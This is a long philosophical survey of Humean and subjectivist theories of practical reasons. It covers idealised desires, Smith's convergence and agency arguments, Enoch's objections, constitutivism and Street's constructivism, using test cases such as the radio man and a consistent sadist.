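T. M. Scanlon used the example of the radio man to argue that desiring something usually involves seeing something good about it. Copp and Sobel object that a baby can want its mother to cuddle it before it has any concept of goodness. Seeing something good about turning on radios also wouldn't be enough to give the radio man a desire, because if he kept thinking how nice it would be for every radio to be on, he might only have an obsessive thought in addition to his obsessive habit.

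Smithies and Weiss assume that the radio man acts intentionally. For example, he enters a room because he believes there is a radio in it, and stays out if he believes someone has wired the radio to a bomb. But he never feels attracted to turning radios on. On their view, a basic desire, one a person has for no further reason, is a disposition to feel attraction or aversion. He has no such disposition, so he has no basic desire to turn on radios.

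Smithies and Weiss mainly argue that people have a reason only if reflection would make it rational for them to believe that they have it. When the radio man reflects, he finds nothing to be said for turning on radios, whereas someone who feels drawn to an act can notice that feeling, which presents the act in a positive light. But they apply this requirement only to subjective reasons, and Schroeder's theory is about objective reasons. A Humean about objective reasons could still adopt their account of desire, which can be stated without mentioning reasons, but would need another argument for it.

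Schroeder's account of desire may count the radio man as having a desire to turn on radios. On this account, a person has a desire when certain considerations strike him as salient and move him to act. Smithies and Weiss object that the thought of radios upstairs might grab the man's attention and move him to go up and turn them on, without his feeling at all positive about it.

None of these accounts excludes Lucille or Margaret, who may plan carefully, feel strongly attracted to their projects and see something good in them. Copp and Sobel's account still allows the desires of infants and animals to give them reasons. Requiring a thought about goodness would remove many of those reasons, although a hungry animal seems to have a reason to look for food. If only dispositions to feel can ground reasons, a creature that pursued goals without feeling anything would have no reasons on a Humean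 theory. Humeans who want every possible agent to have a reason not to torture would then have to deny that such a creature is an agent.

### Testing desires for information and coherence

A Humean could say that only some desires give reasons, instead of changing what counts as a desire. Shafer-Landau and McPherson both object that Schroeder lets uninformed desires give reasons. Schroeder replies that he could easily restrict the theory to informed desires, as long as he didn't describe the restriction in normative terms. He counted uninformed desires partly to show how much his pragmatic reply could handle.

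A test of information works well in Bernard Williams's case of a man who wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is petrol. If he knew, he would no longer want to drink it. Margaret might also change her mind if she vividly understood what building a spacecraft involves, but Lucille is probably not missing any relevant facts. A test of coherence would exclude Lucille's desire only if it conflicted with other things she wants, and Sharon Street accepts that even a perfectly coherent Caligula could have reason to torture people. Neither test settles whether the radio man's state is a desire at all.

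Such tests could also exclude desires that a Humean needs to explain moral reasons. Schroeder suggested that moral agents might have moral reasons because they want other people's love or esteem. Suppose a man's only social desire is to be admired by his neighbours, and he would lose that desire if he knew what they were like. A theory that counted only the current desires he would keep if he were informed would imply that he has no such moral reason.

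### Accepting the reasons

A Humean who simply accepts the unwelcome reasons excludes no desires, so she keeps all the reasons she needs. How much she has to accept varies from case to case. It is not very hard to believe that Margaret has a reason to build a spacecraft if the cost and the other things she could do with her life outweigh that reason. Smithies and Weiss take this view of Donald Davidson's example of a man who has a yen to drink a can of paint. They think that the yen gives him a reason to drink it, but that he has a much stronger reason not to, because it would make him ill. If he had no reason to believe that it would make him ill, or no reason to care, the yen might even make it rational to drink the paint.

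Accepting that the radio man has a reason is less attractive, because then merely being in a state that makes him do something would count in favour of doing it. Smithies and Weiss therefore deny that he has a reason but accept that the paint drinker has one. This answers the complaint about thin states and makes the complaint about pointless desires less troubling.

It does not help with Lucille, who feels strongly drawn to murder and may have nothing else she cares about as much. A proportionalist can say that she is wicked and that everyone who wants to stay alive has a strong reason to stop her, but cannot say that her own reason to murder is weak.

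## Theories that count only improved desires

Many subjectivists count only idealised desires, those people would have if they were better informed or more coherent. Idealising can remove reasons, as with Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin, but it can also add them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives an example of each. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone else would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. If only actual desires counted, the marriage would be good for the woman, and eating pineapple would not be good for the other person. Sobel is writing about what is good for people, but he thinks the same points apply to reasons for action.

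Adding reasons in this way allows a new reply to the too-few-reasons objection. Even if none of Liz's current desires gives her a reason not to torture, she might have one because she would want not to torture if her desires were improved. Whether she would want this depends on what the improvement involves.

### Information, imagination and coherence

The most influential version is the full-information account, which counts what a person, starting as she is, would prefer if she knew what each of her options would really be like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them, leaving moral considerations aside, then that one is better for her. Many philosophers have developed or endorsed such accounts, including Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton.

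Michael Smith adds further requirements, and in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he reviews the conditions he thinks a person's desires must meet to escape reasoned criticism. Her beliefs about how to achieve her ends must be free of ignorance and error. Following Williams, Smith also criticises someone who does not want a thing that she would want for its own sake if she vividly imagined it. He treats this as a kind of incoherence, because someone who is pleased by the thought of something should also be disposed to bring it about. A person's final desires should also be suitably general and fit together into a unified set. Parfit's man who does not care about future Tuesdays would presumably fail this last test.

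None of these conditions refers to what is worth wanting, so a Humean can use them to explain reasons without first assuming that people have reason to want some things and not others.

### The ideal self as example or adviser

An improved self could determine a person's reasons in two ways. On the example model, she has reason to do what her improved self would do. On the adviser model, she has reason to do what her improved self would want her to do, given how she actually is.

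Jurjako explains the difference with a case from Smith. A man loses so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. His improved self would calmly walk over and shake hands. If the angry man follows this example, he may hit his opponent once he gets close. An adviser who knew how angry he was would tell him to leave the court politely.

In Smith's later example, a man wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. He can eat a chocolate now or an apple that will give him more pleasure in the long run. His improved self would simply eat the apple. But the sight of the chocolate has made the actual man irrational, and he can resist it only through painful self-control. Suppose that the apple would give him 10 units of pleasure and the chocolate 7. If the pain of resisting cancels out 2 units, the apple still leaves him with 8, and an adviser would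 recommend it. If the pain cancels out 5, the apple leaves him with only 5, and the adviser would tell him to eat the chocolate. On the example model, he should eat the apple in both cases, because his improved self has no temptation to resist.

The adviser model is clearly better here, but it does not settle what Liz has reason to do. Her adviser is an improved version of Liz, who might still be indifferent to children's pain. If so, her adviser would have no objection to torture.

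### Smith's convergence argument

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to derive universal reasons from improved desires. He believed that ordinary moral thought is committed to moral rationalism and to moral reasons that do not depend on what anyone happens to want. But he saw that two people could have fully informed, general and coherent desires and still want different things. If each person's improved desires fixed her own reasons, morality would vary from person to person.

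Smith therefore added a further condition. In outline, his argument was as follows:

1. People have reasons only if everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would converge on the same final desires.
2. Everyone would converge in this way.
3. So people have reasons, and these do not depend on the desires they happen to start with.

The first premise is about what it means to have a reason, and someone could accept it while believing that nobody has any. The second premise has to show that people do have reasons.

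The convergence has to include every possible agent. Suppose everyone alive wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but only by accident, and other possible people who wanted something else would have different reasons. Smith thought morality could not be objective if it rested on such an accident.

The condition also applied to non-moral reasons, which makes Ronnie and Bradley look like counterexamples. Smith expected the shared non-moral desires to be variations on a desire to satisfy whatever final desires one happens to have. On this view, the two men's improved selves could agree that Ronnie should go dancing and Bradley should stay at home.

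Smith defended the second premise by arguing that it is incoherent to believe that something is desirable and not desire it, so an argument that changes someone's beliefs about what is desirable should also change her desires. People can argue about such beliefs through reflective equilibrium, which means comparing general principles with judgments about particular cases and revising both until they fit. Smith expected that as religious thinking lost influence and people got better at critical thinking, these arguments would improve and people would come to agree. In his view, ideal reasoners would share all their beliefs about what is desirable, and so all their final desires, and someone like Liz would be argued out of her indifference.

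### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith now thinks this argument fails. He explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent at reflective equilibrium. Each examines the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with contractualist ones, which do not always favour producing the greatest total benefit.

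If ideal reasoners converge, then when reasoners end up with different desires, at least one of them must fall short of the ideal, but it is hard to say which. The conclusions people reach by reflective equilibrium are only as credible as the judgments they start from. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath had raised this problem against Smith's argument. An ideal reasoner therefore has to start from credible judgments, and the obvious way to identify these is as the ones that lead to knowledge of what is desirable. Smith cannot say this without circularity, because on his theory what is desirable is whatever ideal reasoners would converge on wanting, so he would already need to know who the ideal reasoners are.

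In 1994, he tried to avoid this circle by saying that people who start from bad premises are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he could not explain what these faults are without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. When Scanlon dismisses Singer's premises, for example, this might be arrogance or good judgment, depending on who is right.

Because the argument is circular, Smith had no independent grounds for expecting ideal reasoners to agree, though this does not show that they would disagree. But he had made their agreement a condition of anyone's having reasons, so he could not give up the second premise and still hold that people have reasons. He accepts that if the book's arguments were all there was to go on, it would be unsurprising to conclude, as some readers have, that nothing is morally desirable.

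Smith also thinks it was a mistake to require convergence on non-moral matters, where people can decide how to live based on whatever they happen to want. He still believes in universal moral reasons, but he now derives them from what it is to be an ideal agent.

### Tests that are too weak or too strong

Smith's difficulty is an instance of a general dilemma. If improving someone's desires is purely formal, and only corrects mistakes and removes conflicts, strange desires can survive it. *Yes, the Theory Is Abstemious, But* (Reitsma 2017) discusses Rachel Cohon's example of a basic desire to stick one's finger in goo. The person may know exactly what goo feels like, and the desire need not conflict with anything else he wants. Hume, whom Reitsma quotes, went further and thought it was not contrary to reason even to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger.

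Vivid imagination is the most promising of the formal tests, because many people who are indifferent to suffering would care if they pictured it clearly. But on Smith's interpretation, someone fails the test only if what she feels when she imagines something doesn't match what she is disposed to do. If Liz pictures a child in pain and feels nothing, there is no mismatch.

A richer test could require a fully rational person to care about suffering. Liz would then have a reason not to torture, but only because the theorist had assumed that suffering is worth preventing, which is what the objectivist already believed. Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, warns that subjectivists must define rationality by procedures, such as correcting errors of fact and reasoning, without assuming what is valuable. He doubts that even the six rational principles Smith lists in a later article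 meet this standard, and thinks only the first two are clearly suitable for a naturalistic subjectivist.

One way to resist the dilemma is to question how deliberation makes a desire rational. On the usual Humean view, as Strandberg describes it in *Neo-Humean rationality and two types of principles*, it is rational for someone to have the desires she would acquire by deliberating rationally from her actual desires. Since people start with different desires, they can be expected to end with different ones. In his convergence argument, Smith denies that this follows. Other philosophers hold that some final desires are rational in themselves, or that recognising a principle of reason can motivate people who had no relevant desire beforehand.

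Strandberg accepts that deliberation starts from actual desires and that its results vary. But he argues that deliberation is only a way of acquiring a desire, and that a rational principle explains why the desire is rational. Suppose someone wants to visit her sister and can get there only by train. It is rational for her to want a ticket because she needs one to achieve her end, whether or not she thinks the matter through. If principles explain why desires are rational, there might be a principle that makes it rational for a person to have a desire she would not acquire by deliberating. It could then be rational for Liz to want not to torture, even if deliberation would never lead her to want this.

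This shows that a Humean can accept that deliberation leads different people to different desires without accepting that what it is rational to want varies in the same way. It does not yet show that Liz has a reason. The principle that people should want the means to their ends supports different desires in different people, so Strandberg needs another principle that supports the same moral desires in everyone. He hopes to find one by extending the idea of coherence. But if Liz's desires already fit together, a critic will ask what her indifference fails to cohere with, and Strandberg cannot simply answer that children's pain matters.

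### Why a subjectivist should improve desires at all

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005). If desires are the source of reasons, it is unclear why a subjectivist should prefer improved desires to the ones people have. Sobel sets out Enoch's analogy with a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery before relying on it, because the correct time is independent of the watch, which might be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, checking the battery would not make the reading more correct. Enoch argues that improving desires likewise makes sense if desires detect independent facts about value, but subjectivists deny that they do.

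Subjectivists have a natural rationale for counting actual desires, but doing so gives the wrong verdict about the petrol and the marriage. Counting improved desires instead gives better verdicts, but Enoch thinks that this alone cannot justify the change, since one could construct many theories to fit the same verdicts.

David Lewis suggested that ordinary practice supports counting only improved desires, because people trust their desires more when they are well acquainted with the options. Enoch replies that people do this because they think they are discovering what is valuable. He accepts that a subjectivist could call this ordinary view mistaken and propose a revised one, and he concedes that his objection has less force against such a theory.

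Sobel thinks there is a simpler rationale, which is that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. He compares providing it with carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can do all this without any view about which flavour she ought to like best. Sobel also doubts that subjectivists chose full information to get the verdicts they wanted, because it is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

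In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejected this defence. The ice-cream test resembles checking a watch in that there is already a fact about which flavour the person would like. But this fact is about her tastes, not the objective merits of vanilla, so a subjectivist can try to discover it without giving up subjectivism. The rationale works best when someone already has a desire based on a false picture. The woman, for example, wants the marriage she imagines, which is not available. In the pineapple case, there is no desire to correct, so a subjectivist must also explain why a desire that someone merely would have should count.

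Even if Sobel is right, his rationale justifies only giving people a more accurate view of their options. It does not explain why their desires should also be general or unified, or why everyone's desires should have to agree.

### Jurjako and a simpler subjectivism

These questions came up again in a 2026 symposium in the journal *Prolegomena* on Marko Jurjako's book *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*. According to Jurjako, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if, in conditions where she is rational, she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact. He assumes only a thin notion of rationality, close to the ability to pursue one's ends effectively, and leaves its details open.

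Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that subjectivists don't need to improve desires. They need only actual basic desires and a principle that people have reasons to take effective means to satisfying them. Reitsma imagines a traveller in a great hurry who takes the shortest road, blamelessly unaware that it is flooded. He reasoned well, but the longer road was advisable because it would have got him there sooner. Likewise, Williams's drinker may be reasoning well when he raises the glass, but he wants gin, and drinking petrol will not give him any. His actual desire and the facts are enough to explain why he should put the glass down.

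Reitsma adds that the process of improvement could change people's desires in irrelevant ways. He borrows an example from Donald Hubin, in which vividly grasping some facts about number theory would happen to affect a man physiologically and make him want to put pebbles in his navel. This hardly seems to give the man, who knows nothing about number theory, a reason to do so. Similarly, the drinker might become so frightened by the thought of dishonest waiters that he never wanted to order a drink again. Reitsma also describes a man who usually helps outcasts but has temporarily lost the desire to. Vivid information about people's suffering might restore his concern, or it might convince him that the problem is hopeless, which is especially awkward for anyone who hopes that more information would make everyone moral.

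Jurjako replies that Reitsma is unknowingly relying on a kind of improvement. He thinks that calling it advisable to put down the glass means that a rational and better-informed person would advise it. He also denies that his theory requires anyone to deliberate in a way that might frighten them. An adviser can take the drinker's desires as they are and tell him what is in the glass.

But Reitsma can say that the longer road would be quicker even if nobody were in a position to recommend it, so talk of an adviser only describes the facts vividly. The adviser model also does not rule out Hubin's case by itself, because the adviser might come to want the actual man to have pebbles in his navel. Jurjako avoids this only by keeping the man's current desires fixed, which brings his theory close to Reitsma's. The theories differ more when information would change what someone wants for its own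 sake. If the person who has never tasted pineapple has no broader desire that it would satisfy, such as a desire for pleasant tastes, Reitsma's theory implies that he has no reason to try it.

Jurjako thinks the remaining disagreement is about how much authority basic desires have. He thinks that people can revise even these as they reflect, and that their ideals are as much a part of them as their urges. Reitsma also allows that a person's other desires may give grounds for disregarding a particular one. But he is fairly relaxed about strange desires, and says he would be inclined to welcome an urge to stick his finger in goo as a small protest against bourgeois cleanliness.

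To answer Enoch, Jurjako compares reasons with colours. People may naturally think that objects have their colours independently of anyone who sees them. Some philosophers argue that the science of vision favours a different account, on which something is green if it would look green to ordinary perceivers in normal light. People can still be wrong about colours on this account, for example in bad light, and Jurjako thinks that idealisation similarly allows them to be wrong about their reasons. Tanyi doubts that the two revisions are comparable. People can change their theory of colour without much loss, but if they stop believing that reasons have an authority of their own, they may have eliminated reasons instead of revising their view of them.

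Jurjako also questions whether ordinary thought is as objectivist as Enoch supposes, and cites surveys of what people believe about morality. Tanyi objects that a belief in objective morality is not the same as a theory of reasons, and that Enoch was concerned with what people's practices presuppose, which quick survey answers may not reveal. Jurjako responds that newer studies try to elicit more reflective judgments. He adds that he doesn't need ordinary people to be subjectivists, because even neutral evidence would undermine Enoch's claim that they are committed to objectivism.

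Parfit had made a related challenge, based on the advice that people ought to learn about the possible outcomes of an important decision beforehand so that they can form better-informed aims. He argued that this advice makes sense only if outcomes have features that give people reasons to want or avoid them, whatever their present desires. Jurjako answers that the features of outcomes can give people reasons that depend on their own concerns. Tanyi points out that in the book this answer seemed to make Jurjako's theory true by definition. A claim about someone's reasons might then only restate a psychological fact about what she would want in certain conditions. Jurjako now says that his wording was unfortunate, and that he can specify when claims about reasons are true without defining the word "reason". Tanyi himself mentions another possible reply to Parfit, that the advice is about how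 to make decisions and not about what makes something a reason.

Jurjako thinks most people will usually find it reasonable to follow widely accepted moral norms, because they are social creatures who live under shared institutions. Unlike Smith in 1994, he does not expect rationality to lead everyone to the same conclusions, so his theory leaves Liz without a reason not to torture if nothing she cares about, on reflection, counts against it.

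## Deriving shared reasons from what every agent must want

Jurjako's theory leaves Liz without a reason to refrain from torture because it sets no limit on what an agent might care about. Constitutivists think there is a limit. If being an agent required wanting some particular thing, everyone who acts would want it, so on a desire-based theory they could all share the reasons that this desire supports.

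### Velleman's aim of making sense

David Velleman thinks every agent has a drive towards self-understanding. In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) describes someone who is crying uncontrollably, then gets a hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. By then she knows what she is crying about, sees that crying makes sense, and carries on partly for that reason. If she had no idea what she was crying about, she would wonder why she was doing it and the tears would taper off. Velleman thinks her crying becomes an action because it is guided by what makes sense.

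Her main motive is still grief. The drive towards self-understanding is a second-order motive that affects how she acts on her other motives by reinforcing or opposing them. In *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, Clark (2014) quotes Velleman's comparison with efficiency, which people can pursue only while pursuing something else. An action "makes sense" if the agent's motives, habits and character explain it in everyday psychological terms, whether or not it is moral.

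Action aims at making sense, and this aim yields reasons in the same way that belief's aim of truth does. A man's gold ring is a reason to believe that he is married if it indicates that the belief is true. Likewise, a fact is a reason to do something if it indicates that doing it would make sense. The dancing at the party is therefore a reason for Ronnie to go, because going is what one would expect of someone who loves to dance.

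Not every action seems to have this aim. Hazlett (2009), reviewing Velleman's book *How We Get Along*, points out that when he eats a bagel because he is hungry, his action makes sense, but he is not trying to do something that makes sense. Velleman can reply that the drive is largely unconscious, and he cites experiments in which people changed their attitudes or behaviour to fit what they had come to believe about themselves. Such experiments may show that humans have the drive, but they cannot show that every possible agent must have it.

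Clark has a different objection. Anyone searching for her keys must want to find her keys, and anyone searching for a dog must want to find the dog, but it does not follow that all searchers want the same thing. Similarly, someone crying may aim to make sense in her crying, and someone cooking may aim to make sense in his cooking, without the two sharing an aim. Velleman answers that people have the aim before they settle on an action. Someone deciding whether to cook or go out wants to do whichever makes more sense, so her aim cannot be specific to cooking.

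Even if this answer succeeds, a shared aim need not produce shared reasons. Clark points out that what makes sense for a person may always depend on desires she happens to have. If Liz is cruel and indifferent to suffering, torture may make perfect sense for her. Hazlett imagines a committed racist who can find no intelligible way to drink from the same fountain as the people she despises, so Velleman's theory seems to imply that she has reason not to drink from it.

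Velleman's route to morality is less direct. He compares people to improvising actors, who can make sense of their own parts only if they understand what the others are doing. It is easier to understand oneself within a shared and open way of life, so people who aim at self-understanding will tend over time towards ways of life that resemble a morality. The publisher's description of *How We Get Along* calls practical reasoning "pro-moral", although such reasoning does not require anyone to act morally. Clark observes that this could be true even if all reasons depended on contingent desires, because living together might gradually change what people want. Velleman's account gives Liz some reason to join a decent way of life if she would understand herself better there, but it does not guarantee her a reason to spare a particular child.

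Schroeder complains that a reason of this kind, unlike an overdetermined one, would disappear if Liz lost a single desire, the drive towards self-understanding. Velleman can answer that Liz could lose this drive only by ceasing to be an agent, and that nobody expects things that are not agents to have reasons. But the explanation may still seem wrong, since it is odd to say that the reason Liz should not torture a child is that she would make less sense to herself if she did.

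### Smith's argument from the nature of agency

Smith looks for desires that every ideal agent must have, even if ordinary agents can lack them. He has given up his earlier argument that moral reasoning would lead everyone to the same desires, and he now wants to start without any moral assumptions. Anyone who asks what she can know by reflection alone is already doing something in order to find out, so she can discover that she is an agent. From there, the argument runs roughly as follows:

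1. "Agent" is a kind with its own standard of success.
2. An ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do, in her actual circumstances and in any others she might face.
3. If two theories of reasons are otherwise equally good, the better one is the one on which ideal agents succeed more reliably.
4. On a Humean theory, even an ideal agent's success is fragile, because her desires may change and other agents may interfere.
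5. Her success would be less fragile if all ideal agents wanted everyone to have the capacities of agency and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
6. So a theory on which ideal agents must have these two desires is better than the Humean theory.
7. What a person has reason to do depends on what her ideal counterpart would want her to do. So everyone has reasons to help others and not to interfere with them.

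Step 1 relies on Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea of a "goodness-fixing kind", a kind whose nature sets the standard for being a good member of it. A parasite, for example, feeds on a host at the host's expense, and some parasites are better at this than others. Calling one a good parasite implies nothing about whether its existence is good. Agents form and act on beliefs about how to get what they want, and they too can be better or worse at this. Smith counts kangaroos, infants and perhaps some insects as agents, but he thinks that only those who can understand criticism for failing to act on a reason have normative reasons. Schroeder, by contrast, thinks that young children have reasons.

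The fragility in step 4 remains even if the agent knows every means to her ends and has coherent desires. Smith adds self-control, which could be as simple as a disposition to pinch oneself when about to act against one's better judgment, if the pain restores the right motivation. But self-control does not prevent conflicts between what someone wants now and what she will want later. The scholar who will care only about money in old age may now have most reason to spend all he has on books, even though this will make it impossible for him to do what he will then have most reason to do.

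Other people create a similar problem. A Humean can suppose that their desires happen to fit with the agent's, that she can dominate them, or that they are too isolated to affect her. If none of these holds, other people may stop her from acting on her reasons. Smith thinks his own theory protects her better, because agents who lost the desire not to interfere would still have a reason not to, and could use self-control to act on it. On a Humean theory, they might have no such reason.

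Torturing a child interferes with the child's pursuit of what it wants, so Liz's ideal counterpart would want her not to do it. Liz therefore has a reason to refrain, even if refraining promotes nothing she wants. Smith calls this an anti-Humean theory, because the counterpart's concern for others does not come from improving Liz's own desires. Ronnie's reason to go dancing, though, still depends on what he happens to want. Smith admits that the argument leaves the content and weight of the moral reasons very vague. The argument therefore does not settle how much Liz's reason counts against her other reasons. Smith suggests that people might make the moral reasons more definite by agreeing on social rules.

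### From one's own future to everyone else's

Smith's argument moves from concern for one's own later agency to concern for everyone's, but the two differ in who benefits from restraint. If the scholar saves some money, his restraint now makes him more successful later. If Liz refrains from interfering with a child, she protects the child's agency and not her own. Her own success depends on whether other people interfere with her, so she would be just as secure if everyone else had the desire not to interfere and she lacked it.

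Smith closes this gap by stipulating that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. Any desire required of one is then required of all, so a required desire not to interfere protects each from the rest. But Smith needs to justify this stipulation, because the standard in step 1 seemed to rank agents individually. A parasite may feed better if other parasites leave its host alone, but it can be an excellent parasite without caring about other parasites. Smith could say that agents can succeed reliably only as a community. The argument would then be about what makes a community of agents work well, and Liz could ask why that determines what she has reason to do.

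Sobel's point that a person's future concerns are her own, while a stranger's are not, also counts against the step from oneself to everyone. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, Sobel (2016) adds that people think it makes sense to try harder to avoid their own future agony than a stranger's, and that they would still be confident they had a reason to avoid their own even if every attempt to derive morality from reason failed.

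Step 3 is also open to question. On a theory that gave people reason to pursue only very easy things, they would succeed very reliably, but that would hardly show that the theory was true. Smith also compares theories on other grounds, and he claims only that his theory does better than the Humean one. He leaves the argument that it is the best theory for another occasion.

Even the choice of "agent" as the relevant kind is open to dispute. Schafer, in *Constitutivism about Reasons*, points out that each of us belongs to many kinds with their own standards, and that there are several conceptions of a rational agent. A minimal Humean conception, a richer Kantian one and one specific to human beings may support different reasons. Smith thinks agency is special because it is part of the basic structure of the world that reflection reveals. Schafer doubts that a description of us determines our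 reasons just because it is metaphysically fundamental.

### Markovits's argument from the value of one's ends

Julia Markovits tries to reach moral reasons from a theory of reasons that is closer to subjectivism. In *Moral Reason* (2014), she argues that people's reasons depend on what they would value after procedurally rational deliberation, which assumes nothing about which ends are worthwhile. As Sobel reconstructs it, her argument has four steps:

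1. What a person values after such deliberation gives her reasons.
2. She needs a unified explanation of why it does.
3. It is not enough to say that each person's values give reasons to that person alone.
4. The best explanation is that her ends matter because she matters. Other people matter in the same way, so their ends give her reasons too.

If this is right, Liz cannot coherently think that wanting coffee gives her a reason to get some but that the child's concerns give her none. Markovits thinks this conclusion supports Kant's principle that one must treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means.

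Step 2 rules out an agent who says only that she has a reason to eat pomegranates if she values eating them, a reason to play Parcheesi if she values playing it, and so on. Markovits finds such a list arbitrary. Sobel replies that accepting many unconnected facts may be a fault without being a contradiction. He also thinks a subjectivist can explain them all with the single principle that whatever a person rationally values gives that person a reason.

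The dispute is therefore about step 3. Markovits suspects that we can recognise a parent's special reason to benefit her child only if we see some value, for everyone, in parents' benefiting their children. Sobel notes that she does not argue for this. Markovits also says that someone who cared only about stamp collecting and dismissed everyone else's values would lack humility. This is a good objection to someone who thinks her own values give everyone reasons and other people's values give nobody any. But a subjectivist treats everyone alike, since she says that the child's values give the child reasons just as Liz's values give Liz reasons.

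Step 4 also has a rival, the view that happiness is what makes everyone's ends matter. Markovits replies that some people value things that do not reduce to happiness. A physicist, for example, might pursue knowledge at the cost of his own well-being. She thinks we should presume that his ends matter as much as anyone's. A reviewer of *Moral Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this presumption is about as contestable as the moral conclusion she wants to reach. Someone who doubted that they had moral reasons would probably doubt the presumption too.

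### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's objection applies to any attempt to derive reasons from agency. He imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without whatever aim or capacity the constitutivist says all agents must have. Suppose someone tells Liz that she cannot be an agent unless she cares about self-understanding. She might answer that she is happy to be a shmagent and ask why she should be an agent. If she needs a reason to be an agent, Enoch argues, then facts about what agency involves cannot explain where all reasons come from.

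One common reply is that Liz cannot escape agency. Asking for a reason is already a form of deliberation, so she can raise the question only as an agent. But the fact that she cannot stop an activity does not by itself show that she should care about its standards. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) defends constitutivism differently, arguing that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standards comes from.

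A better reply is to deny that Liz needs a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents genuine reasons even if nobody had a reason to be one. Similarly, being Anne's father can give Larry a reason to support her whether or not he had any reason to become a father. Humeans should find this reply easy to accept, because they say that Ronnie's love of dancing explains his reason to go to the party and that he needs no reason to love dancing.

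This removes a general obstacle to constitutivism, but the constitutivist still has to show that some particular aim belongs to agency and gives people reasons. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, describes a common complaint that constitutivists use a very general notion of agency to argue that nobody can escape it, then switch to a richer, optional kind to derive interesting requirements. Liz plainly cannot avoid having aims and acting on beliefs about how to achieve them, but it is far less clear that she must care about everyone's agency. Walden thinks the complaint has to be made against each argument separately, since a flaw in one account of agency does not rule out a better one.

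Smith partly avoids the complaint because he says that Liz can be an agent without caring about others, though not an ideal one. She can then ask why she should be an ideal agent. Smith can answer that her reasons depend on what an ideal version of her would want, whether or not she wants to be ideal. That answer depends on his argument that an ideal agent would care about others.

### A Humean version

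Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, rejects the theories of Velleman, Smith and others but tries to use their strategy within a Humean view. He begins with agents who act on desires and beliefs, and adds the principle that it is irrational not to want what one believes to be the best means to one's ends. An agent's reasons then depend on the desires of an idealised version of her, whose dispositions and capacities must stay the same when her circumstances change slightly.

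From this Leffler argues that everyone has reasons to cooperate with other cooperative agents so that they can all satisfy their desires. These reasons are universal, but unlike Smith's, they do not require an ideal agent to value other people's agency for its own sake. They also cover less of morality. Liz's reason to cooperate with cooperative agents might count against cheating her neighbours, but a small child may be unable to cooperate with her, so Leffler would need a further argument to show that she has a reason not to torture the child.

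## Humean constructivism and the consistent sadist

Leffler bases shared reasons on a modest account of what agents are like, and Sharon Street's account is even more modest. She agrees that certain standards apply to anyone who values anything, but she denies that any moral conclusion follows from them. Her view, Humean constructivism, therefore allows that a thoroughly consistent sadist could have reason to torture people.

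### What valuing involves

Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's 2008 definition. A fact X is a reason for a person A to do Y when the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgements about reasons. Only A's standpoint and ordinary facts about the world affect whether the judgement withstands scrutiny.

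People can still be wrong about their reasons. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, describes Laura, who takes the fact that a dish contains bluefin tuna as a reason to order it. She also thinks people shouldn't order endangered species, but she doesn't know bluefin tuna is one. Her judgement about the dish is mistaken by her own standards, even before she finds out. She could make the same mistake if she knew all the facts but failed to connect them.

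Street bases reasons on valuing instead of desire. A desire may simply be directed at a doughnut, whereas valuing involves experiencing some things as counting in favour of others. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, quotes her examples: the fact that a friend lent her a car two months ago seems to her to count in favour of doing the friend a favour now, and someone's youth and inexperience seem to rule out a harsh reply. Street can therefore answer Quinn's case of the radio man. He sees nothing in favour of turning on radios, so he doesn't value doing it and, on her theory, has no reason to.

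Street explains reasons by judgements about reasons, which may look like the circle that Schroeder wanted to avoid. She replies that we can recognise what someone values without first deciding what is valuable. But her theory does not define "reason" in non-normative terms, so it is less ambitious than Schroeder's in this respect.

Street thinks that valuing has standards built into it, much as being a parent involves having a child. Suppose Ann judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, meaning reason enough to settle the matter. She believes that flying is the only way to do it, yet judges that she has no reason at all to board a plane. According to Street, nobody can hold all three attitudes at once in full awareness. A set of course notes, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), breaks the rest of her argument into steps:

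1. If Ann judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and is fully aware that flying is the only way, she also judges that she has a reason to fly.
2. So if flying really is the only way, Ann has a reason to fly by her own lights, whether or not she knows that it is the only way.
3. So the judgement that she has a reason to fly withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements.
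4. So she has a reason to fly.

The notes allow that the first three steps may follow from what valuing is, but argue that the fourth needs a further normative assumption. Suppose Ann judges that Bob has conclusive reason to get to Rome. From Ann's point of view, Bob then has a reason to fly, but he may really have no such reason. To reach the fourth step, Street must assume that people's judgements about their own reasons have an authority that their judgements about other people's reasons lack. This assumption is harder to accept when the person judging is a sadist than when Ann is planning a trip.

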